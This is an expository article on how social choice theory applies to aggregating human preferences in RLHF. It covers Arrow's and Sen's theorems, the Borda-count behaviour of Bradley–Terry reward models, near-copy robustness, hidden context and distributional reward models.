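# Social Choice Theory and the Aggregation of Human Preferences in AI Alignment

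## Human feedback as voting, and what the impossibility theorems show

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. It was first developed for elections and committees. Researchers have recently applied it to language models, because developers train these models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, and people disagree. Some procedure has to combine those conflicting judgments into one model, even if nobody chose it with voting in mind. Economists proved decades ago that every such procedure lacks at least one property that people tend to want from it. Researchers disagree about how much those proofs should worry developers, and much of the disagreement is about how the training works.

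### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned to produce text. Developers first show human evaluators a prompt with two answers and ask them to pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer to a prompt a single number, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

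Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how the numbers relate to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the rewards. A wins 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Developers adjust the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. One shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts DPO with the standard pipeline.

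Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. For mathematics and programming, they can reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check, without using anyone's preferences. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that such verifiable rewards do not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to check. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), the company trained the Super model on verifiable rewards and human feedback together, sending each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. It also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learned to imitate that teacher on 20% of the prompts in one round of training and 30% in the next. The smaller Lightning model had no RLHF stage. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1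 and Mythos 5.1 describes training toward the values in a written constitution, and still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

Some RLHF work has moved away from the Bradley–Terry formula. NVIDIA uses generative reward models, which are language models that reason in text before they score an answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these generalize better than Bradley–Terry models. But NVIDIA also trained its generative reward model on human preference data, and the model still has to give an answer a single score even where the people behind the data disagreed.

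### Disagreement is not noise

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) observes that RLHF methods treat people's choices as noisy reflections of one true reward function. Sometimes this is accurate. Suppose 55% of evaluators pick answer A over answer B. The answers may be about equally good, so that everyone hesitates. Or 55% may firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B, because the prompt asks about abortion or how blunt a doctor should be with a dying patient. If each evaluator judges the pair only once, the data look the same in both cases, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the same reward gap of 0.2, which would be read as "A is slightly better". Distinguishing the cases would require asking the same people again, since only the hesitant evaluators would often switch.

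More data helps when raters disagree because they are unsure, since their errors average out. If they firmly disagree, more data only measures the split more precisely, and someone must still decide how the model should treat the minority's preferences. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) make a corresponding distinction between generalizing people's preferences to new answers and aggregating preferences that conflict. They write that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalizing.

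### Three answers and no majority winner

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the classic theorems of social choice to RLHF, beginning with a small table of evaluators' rankings of three answers.

| Share of evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

When the answers are compared in pairs, A beats B with 55% (the 30% group and the 25% group), B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 70%. Each individual ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a majority cycle. Whichever answer the model gives, a majority would have preferred another one.

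Different voting rules produce different winners here. Under plurality, which counts only first places, B wins with 45%. Instant runoff eliminates C, the answer with the fewest first places, and transfers its 25% to those evaluators' next choice, A, which then beats B by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each rank a different option first.

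A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot reproduce the table. Matching the 55% for A over B requires a reward gap of 0.20, and matching the 75% for B over C requires a gap of 1.10. A's reward must then exceed C's by 1.30, which predicts that 79% of evaluators prefer A to C, but only 30% do. Collecting more comparisons won't fix this, because scalar rewards always rank the options in a single order and the majority preferences are cyclic. The fitted rewards will be a compromise, and the procedure that chooses it is in effect a voting rule.

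### Arrow's theorem

Is any rule the right one? The economist Kenneth Arrow approached the matter in 1951 by listing what one might demand of a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings, however strange.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair, and if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
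- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B. This is the Pareto condition, or unanimity.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five demands. The table shows how particular rules fail. Deciding each pair by majority respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it yields the circle, which is not a ranking. Plurality yields a ranking, with B (45%) above A (30%), but it violates independence. If the 25% group changes its order from C, A, B to A, C, B, then A has 55% of first places and overtakes B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B.

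The rankings in the same table can also be used in a standard proof. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree. By unanimity, all evaluators together are decisive. Suppose any decisive group is split into two parts, one with the 30% ranking and the other with the 45% ranking, while any remaining people have the 25% ranking. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts B above A, it matches the preference of the 45% part alone. If it does not, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, which only the 30% part prefers. By independence, whichever part gets its way will do so whenever people are divided the same way on that pair, however they rank the other options. Unanimity and transitivity extend that part's power to every pair, so this smaller group is also decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves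 a decisive group of one person.

### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no procedure can work for every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and grant at least two people a minimal liberty. A person has this liberty if their own preference decides between some pair of options that differ only in a matter private to them, such as the color of their walls, Sen's example. The theorem does not assume transitivity or independence, so Mishra considers it stronger than Arrow's, though it adds a condition about liberty that Arrow did not impose.

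Mishra's example has two evaluators, here called Ana and Ben, and three statements a model might make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Ana dislikes the party but would rather the model stay neutral, so she ranks the statements "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", from best to worst. Mishra has Ben rank them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". If Ana decides between "fascist" and "complicated", and Ben decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", then Ana eliminates "fascist" and Ben eliminates "complicated". That leaves "not fascist", which unanimity does not rule out, so these rankings produce no contradiction.

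Suppose instead that Ben wants a definite verdict above all, and ranks "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last. Ana's say still eliminates "fascist" and Ben's still eliminates "complicated", but now both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", so unanimity eliminates "not fascist" and no statement is left. Sen's story, which the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* retells, has the same structure. A prude would like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it.

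Even with the repair, the example fits poorly, because whether a party is fascist is hardly Ana's or Ben's private business. Mishra has a better example, a student who does not want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. But that chatbot, unlike an election, can give different people different answers. If users care only about their own conversations, they can all get the answers they want. Conflict arises when they also care about what the model tells other people, which *Aggregation* calls having nosy preferences. Such preferences are common and not always meddlesome. For example, most people would like a model to refuse bomb-making instructions to everyone.

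### What follows for developers

Mishra argues that because different voting rules can turn the same judgments into different models, developers should disclose the rule they use, for instance in the model card that accompanies a release, or better still agree on a common one. Mishra also concludes that developers should give up on universal alignment and align models to particular groups or tasks, because no model can respect everyone's private preferences.

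The advice on disclosure is sound, and the table is enough to support it, since plurality picks B and instant runoff picks A. Arrow's theorem does not support it. Mishra summarizes the theorem as showing that there is "no unique voting rule" for RLHF, which would mean that more than one rule is acceptable. The theorem shows instead that no rule meets a certain combination of conditions. It doesn't rank the rules that meet most of those conditions or imply that they are equally good.

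Arrow's theorem still leaves some reasonable rules. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson among social choice theorists is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, since weakening the other conditions tends to leave power with a dictator, a small clique or people with vetoes. *Aggregation* gives the Borda count as an example. Each evaluator's ranking awards an answer one point for every answer below it, and the totals decide. The Borda count meets all of Arrow's other conditions, along with a weaker form of independence that takes into account how far apart an evaluator places two answers. Its drawback is that the order of two answers may depend on which other answers were in the pool. This matters in RLHF because developers choose which answers evaluators see, and because reward learning itself comes close to a Borda count under some conditions.

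Mishra's case for narrow alignment overreaches in a similar way. Sen's theorem shows that no procedure can meet its conditions for some combinations of preferences, not for all of them, so it cannot support Mishra's statement that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some dimension. That may well be true of a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it would depend on what those users want, which is an empirical matter. Narrowing the audience also helps only to the extent that its members agree, since even three people can produce a majority cycle.

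### How far RLHF resembles an election

Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, computer scientists at Berkeley, object to applying the theorems directly to human feedback and list four differences between it and voting.

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Fixed and finite, such as the candidates | All possible prompts and answers, of which evaluators see a sample |
| Ballots | Often a full ranking from every voter | A few comparisons per evaluator, with no control over who judges what |
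| Result | A winner, or a short list of winners | A function that scores any answer, including new ones |
| People | A fixed set of voters | A sample of evaluators, perhaps not representative |

Some familiar criteria are less relevant under these conditions. A rule that forbids ties for first place matters little when nobody is electing a winner, and Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing worry when there are so many options. Other criteria, such as unanimity, need to be restated. Dai and Fleisig represent each answer as a list of features and each evaluator as a set of weights on those features. Under their version of unanimity, if every evaluator in the population, including those who were never asked, would rate one answer above another by more than some margin, the reward model should too, even for answers absent from the training data. This is a stronger requirement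 than unanimity among ballots already cast, and reward models can fail it.

Their rewriting of majority rule is less convincing. In an election, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other by majority. Dai and Fleisig replace the majority with the average difference in reward across the population, so a quarter of evaluators who favor an answer by 4 points would outweigh three quarters who oppose it by 1. One might prefer that outcome, but it requires deciding to count the strength of preferences, and majority rule exists partly to avoid that decision.

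They seem right to call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input cannot work, since the properties a procedure should have depend on the decision. Independence of irrelevant alternatives might matter a great deal where a developer could tilt the results by choosing which answers to show, and much less where the pool of answers is broad and fixed in advance. Still, the four differences do not resolve the disagreement in Mishra's table. A reward model fitted to scattered comparisons must rank A, B and C just as an election must, and with less information.

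Conitzer and colleagues treat the same body of theory as a source of tools. They call the standard practice of fitting one reward model to people who differ a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and argue that developers should make the choices involved deliberately. The first choice is whom to ask, and work on citizens' assemblies offers methods for drawing a small group that represents a large population. The second is what evaluators report, which could be comparisons, rankings, ratings or approvals. The third is what the aggregation rule returns. Instead of a single best answer, it could return a lottery over answers, which suits language models because they already respond at random, or a few answers that together cover what people want. Writing a constitution doesn't avoid these questions, since someone must decide who contributes to it. Conitzer and colleagues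 expect their approach to bring fairer systems, broader public acceptance and fewer factual mistakes, and they support the last point with research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact. Their position paper doesn't measure these benefits, but it does establish that the theory has a good deal to offer beyond the impossibility theorems.

### The impossibility argument in 2026

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) again argue for impossibility. *Mission Impossible*, by Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), replaces rankings with judgments of acceptability. Each cultural or social group deems each action in a given situation either acceptable or not, and a model is universally aligned if it only ever does what all groups accept. The paper's first proposition is that no model can be universally aligned once groups disagree, provided the model cannot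 abstain. The stated assumption is too weak to support this, because it requires only some action that one group accepts and another rejects, and the model could take a different action that both accept. The proposition needs a situation in which no action is acceptable to everyone. Such situations surely exist, but finding out how often they arise would require asking people.

Habib and colleagues go on to argue that aggregation can fail everybody at once. Imagine N groups, each of which fully approves of one action of its own and gives every other action a low approval, ε. A model that picks among the N actions with equal chance gives each group an average approval of (1 + (N − 1)ε)/N. If each group requires at least τ, the model fails all of them once N exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε at 0.1 and τ at 0.5, three groups suffice. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the equal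 chances, which do not follow from maximizing total approval. Every mixture of the N actions yields the same total, including the policy of always doing what one group wants. The result is therefore a warning about one kind of compromise, though it does support the paper's practical suggestion that developers collect richer judgments than comparisons, such as sets of acceptable answers and vetoes. A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers, but not whether they could accept either.

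The other ICML paper, *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026), responds directly to Conitzer and colleagues. It accepts that alignment is a social choice problem but argues that the theorems mark "a boundary, not a solution", because no voting rule can determine which questions should go to a vote. It proposes sorting the rules for a model's behavior before any aggregation. Public prohibitions that people largely agree on are suitable for aggregation. Matters of reasonable disagreement become defaults that users can change, which would work for Ana and Ben as long as neither minds what the other hears. Protections for rights and for vulnerable users become fixed constraints, with a way to appeal. People will also disagree about the sorting, since some will regard as a right what others regard as a matter of taste. The paper treats this as an institutional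 question and argues that developers should state who has the authority to decide it.

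## The voting rule inside reward learning

A Bradley–Terry reward model has to place answers in a single order, even when the majorities behind its training data form a cycle. If developers had unlimited comparisons, and the model could give each answer any reward independently of the rest, the fitted rewards would rank the answers exactly by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate, which is the share of evaluators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers that developers pair it with. This is the Borda count from elections on a different scale. With three answers, an evaluator can give an answer at most 2 points, so an average of 1.2 points is a score of 60%.

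### From the fitting procedure to the Borda count

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every pair of answers comes up equally often. Let P(y, z) be the share of evaluators who prefer answer y to answer z. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this share as σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and fitting finds the rewards that minimize

L = − Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers.

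Now vary r(y) and hold the other rewards fixed. The pair of y and z appears in the sum twice, once for the evaluators who prefer y and once for those who prefer z. Writing σ for the predicted share, the first term contributes −P(y, z)(1 − σ) to the slope of L, and the second contributes (1 − P(y, z))σ. They add up to σ − P(y, z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum the slope is zero, so for every answer y

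Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z)

with both sums running over the other answers z. Each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The model can be wrong about every single pair, as long as the errors for each answer cancel.

We can turn this equation into a ranking by adding one half to both sides, to represent a comparison of y with itself. The right side then increases with y's Borda score, and the left side is F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. F is the same increasing function for every answer, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards to keep them finite when evaluators are unanimous. The penalty adds another increasing term to the left side, so the ranking stays the same.

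The steps above follow the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), but the result is much older than RLHF. The paper traces the equation between predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought it to RLHF. A real reward model can depart from the Borda order because it is a network whose parameters tie the scores of different answers together.

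### The three answers again

In the running example, B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 75% of those with C, so its Borda score is 60%. C scores 47.5% and A scores 42.5%. With A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.47 for B and 0.14 for C.

| Comparison | Evaluators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 38% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 70% | 53% |

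The model predicts the wrong majority winner between A and B. All three predictions are 17 points too low. The errors must be equal because each answer appears in only two comparisons, and its errors in those two must cancel.

B is a defensible choice, since 75% of evaluators rank it first or second. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors broad acceptability over deep support, and they report the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. But B's lead over A depends entirely on C, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. If developers had never shown C, A would outrank B, because 55% of evaluators prefer A to B.

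Some developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a model to those labels amounts to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In this example, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three would get the same reward.

### DPO and the pool of comparisons

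Once the rewards are fixed, the language model that best balances them against the penalty for drifting from the original model gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(k × reward), where k grows as the penalty weakens. If the original model gave A, B and C equally often, B's share would become 43% with k = 1 and 96% with k = 10, so the model can end up almost always giving an answer that had only a modest lead in the voting.

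DPO uses this formula in reverse. It treats the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probability as the answer's reward, and fits these ratios with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ratios follow the Borda order too, so DPO applies the same voting rule even though it skips the reward model.

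They also show that the learned ranking can depend on the mix of answers that evaluators see. In one example, two groups of equal size assign rewards to three answers. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. If the first two answers are equally common, raising the third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second in the learned ranking. This would happen even with infinitely many comparisons.

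Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda order in only 306 of them, and the top option in 136, though survey options are a loose stand-in for chatbot answers. The researchers also give an example in which Borda favors a mediocre option by a small margin. One group loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Medium has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%.

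### Near-copies

Now suppose the pool contains three slightly different wordings of answer A. B narrowly loses to each one, while C easily beats them all. B's score therefore falls to 52.5% and C's rises to 58.75%, making C the top answer even though no evaluator has changed their mind. The extra copies help whichever answer does well against A, but do little for A itself, which reaches only 46.25%.

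Language models make such pools likely, since repeated sampling tends to produce the same answer in many wordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that adding a near-copy barely change the rewards, and prove that standard fitting doesn't meet this requirement. Their method treats every possible answer as a point in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data, and the method weights each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the three copies of A split A's third, and B ranks first again.

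Procaccia and colleagues tested this on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions and also played three types of evaluator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, adding near-copies moved the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to those about art. With weighted fitting, they barely changed the rewards. The experiment shows that the problem can arise with realistic text, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

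The guarantee holds only for the chosen distance measure, and it assumes that people's opinions change gradually with that distance. Two medical answers that differ only in whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams may lie very close together in a numerical representation of the text, though any doctor would consider them different. The weighting also gives a strange answer far from all the others a lot of influence, because it has a large region to itself. Halpern and colleagues say that the method shifts the work from detecting duplicates to deciding when answers count as close. This is still better than letting the number of paraphrases determine the result, but someone has to justify the choice of distance measure.

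### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It may be who the evaluator is, which instructions they followed, or even the day of the week. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

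Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Including it helps by 3.2 on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, and because each comparison counts equally however much the person cares, a Bradley–Terry model scores leaving it out 1.39 higher than including it.

But reward learning doesn't always follow the majority. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer X at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other answers. Y still wins the Borda count, with an average win rate of 65% to X's 60%, because 90% prefer it to Z. Each evaluator in effect scores an answer by its percentile in their own ranking of all the answers, which flattens very strong likes and dislikes. This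 is sometimes welcome, since a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Where disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer, the Borda order matches the order by average utility.

Collecting more comparisons cannot recover the lost information about how strongly evaluators prefer an answer. In one population, half of the evaluators value answer A 3 points above answer B, and the other half value it 1 point below. In a second population, the figures are 1 above and 3 below. A has the higher average value in the first population and B in the second, yet if people simply pick the answer they prefer, both populations split 50–50. Procaccia and colleagues extended the impossibility result to evaluators whose choices include Bradley–Terry noise, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to a wider class of choice models.

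Recovering the average therefore requires some information about who made which judgment. Shirali and colleagues show that having one member of every group judge every pair is enough. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that all groups pick y divided by the probability that all pick z equals e raised to the sum of the groups' reward differences. The average difference is the log of that ratio divided by the number of groups. This method learns only from pairs on which everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. In a simulation with Llama-3-8B and three invented groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts, the method raised a DPO model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a reward model for each group and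 averaging the results would use more of the data, but the developer would have to know the groups.

### The incentive to misreport

Under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same weakness. In the pool with three copies of A, C wins, although the 45% group prefers B. Suppose a third of that group pretends to like C least, reporting B, A, C. C's score then drops from 58.75% to 47.5%, the copies of A rise to 50%, and B wins with 52.5%. But if the whole group does this, A wins, which is the answer they like least.

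*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods built for diverse preferences are also open to manipulation, and that for one of them, a single strategic evaluator can in the worst case ruin the result. A paid evaluator who sees scattered pairs and knows little about other people's judgments would find this hard to exploit. The risk seems greater where feedback comes from the public and a group can coordinate.

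### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. One version gives a mean and a variance, describing a bell curve. The other, called categorical, gives a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training maximizes the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. For bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this is

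Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread stands for disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulates.

The spread also provides a way to test a whole dataset for hidden context. The measure, r², is the variance of the mean scores across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each answer's spread. A value near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, while a low value suggests that something unrecorded affects them.

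To test this, the researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which evaluators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The two halves contained different kinds of prompt, which could have revealed the criterion to a model. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion before they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models. For both versions, r² was lower on the combined data (0.53 for mean-and-variance, 0.41 for categorical) than on helpfulness alone (0.89 and 0.63) or harmlessness alone (0.77 and 0.53). The test detected the mixture, but the two versions differ so much that no single threshold would work for both. A developer who didn't know how a dataset had been labeled would also have no unmixed data to compare it with.

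They then used the reward models to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse models judged each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

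| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

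Learning the spread did not help by itself, and both distributional models did slightly worse than the standard one until the researchers made them risk-averse. The categorical model's jailbreak rate then fell to roughly half the standard model's, but its accuracy was two points lower. A harmful answer that looks very helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other gets a wide spread with a low bottom, which risk aversion penalizes. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. Risk aversion is also a value judgment. It penalizes anything divisive, which is more appropriate for instructions for cutting down a stop sign (one of the test prompts) than for a frank answer to a political question.

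### Distributional reward models since 2024

These results date from 2023–24, and later work has examined what the learned spread means. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and variances, because adding the same number to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number, leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity is fairly harmless on its own, since neither change affects r² or the order of answers at a given percentile. More worryingly, their experiments found that without information beyond the comparisons, the learned spread remained strongly correlated with the learned mean, so it was partly repeating the score.

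Their remedy adds two coarse labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. The chances of clearing each bar give two equations for the two unknowns. They trained on a dataset with split votes, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to supply the labels, and raised accuracy on one benchmark from 73.2% to 80.4%. On another, the new model scored 58.2%, slightly below plain Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. Some of the gain probably comes from the strong outside model's judgment, which has little to do with how people disagree.

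A bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot show two camps with nobody in between. The categorical version can, as can the similar method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed shape. It adapts the technique behind image generators, turning random noise step by step into samples of an answer's score. The paper also reports how often such camps occur. In HelpSteer2, a dataset with several ratings per answer, 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, evaluators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs overall, but agreed completely on harmlessness in 87% of cases.

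Their model produced several peaks for 63% of the answers that split evaluators into low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which ratings differed by at most one point, so several peaks are weak evidence of a real split. Risk-averse scoring improved the model's choice of the best answer by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points across all the settings they tried. The gain was far larger in the jailbreak experiment, where the researchers had built a sharp conflict into the data.

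## When a reward model overrules a unanimous preference

If a Bradley–Terry model can score each answer independently, its rewards follow the Borda order and therefore satisfy Pareto optimality, the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem. But a reward model must also score answers that no evaluator has seen, so it computes every score from one shared set of parameters. Adjusting those parameters to raise one answer's reward changes the rewards of other answers too. As a result, the model can rank one answer above another that every evaluator preferred.

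### Answers as points and evaluators as directions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the problem in a simplified setting that they call linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, each answer is a list of features, here d numbers. Some reward models work in much this way. As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers can remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, treat the numbers that the remaining layers compute as features, and train only a new final layer on people's preferences. The reward of an answer with features x is then a dot product,

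r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

and fitting means choosing the weights θ. Evaluators rank answers by the same formula, using their own weights, which nobody observes. Only the direction of those weights affects the ranking, so one can picture answers as points and evaluators as arrows. The farther an answer lies along an evaluator's arrow, the more that evaluator likes it.

A linear reward cannot always produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the other four possible orders cannot be produced. In general, d features are enough to rank d + 1 answers in any order, as long as the answers' feature vectors are in general position. With more than d + 1 answers,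 some rankings are impossible.

Ge and colleagues test methods of fitting θ for Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The second test requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some θ can produce it, the method outputs that ranking. This test doesn't apply to the running example of A, B and C, where the majorities form a cycle. Even free scores can fail it. If 60% of evaluators rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, majorities prefer A to both other answers, but B wins the Borda count by 70% to 60%. Pareto optimality, which requires respecting unanimous preferences, is much easier to satisfy, since every standard voting rule does so in an ordinary election.

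Reward learning with shared parameters can fail both tests. Ge and colleagues consider any method that minimizes a loss, which is the total penalty for disagreeing with evaluators' choices. They prove that if the penalty is convex and some mild further conditions hold, then for some set of answers and evaluators, the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference and departs from a consistent majority ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and the other penalties in common use. It assumes that the developer has every evaluator's complete ranking, so missing data does not cause the failure.

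### A worked example

In one example, three answers lie at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copies of a and b lie 0.01 to the left of the originals, and the copy of c lies at (−0.01, 0.02). Two thirds of evaluators have the direction (1, 1), and the other third have (−1, 0).

The larger group ranks a first, then its copy, then b, the copy of b, the copy of c, and c. The smaller group ranks the copy of c first, c second, and a last. The groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs, but everyone prefers the copy of c to c.

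| Answer | Features | Reward for the larger group | Reward for the smaller group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of c | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a θ of about (0.46, 0.02), and as the copies move closer to the originals, θ approaches (0.47, 0). With this θ, an answer's reward depends almost entirely on how far to the right it is. The copy of c is slightly to the left of c, so it gets a lower reward. The model predicts that 49.9% of evaluators prefer the copy, even though all of them do. If each answer's score could be fitted freely, regardless of its position, the copy would score well above c, with an average win rate of 47% to c's 27%.

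The fit also fails pairwise majority consistency. The larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the direction (1, 1) produces it, but the fitted model swaps the last two answers. (Ge and colleagues' printed version of this example uses a smaller upward shift for the copy of c, which does not match the direction they state for the larger group. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains a wrong direction and that correcting it saves the theorem. The larger shift used here also works.)

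### Why the unanimous pair loses

The reward model would rank the copy above c only if the second weight in θ were more than half the first. That would fit the one unanimous pair slightly better and the disputed pairs worse. Twelve of the disputed pairs compare answers that are far apart, so even a small change in θ noticeably alters their predicted win rates. The two answers in the unanimous pair are so close together that no θ of moderate size makes their rewards differ by much.

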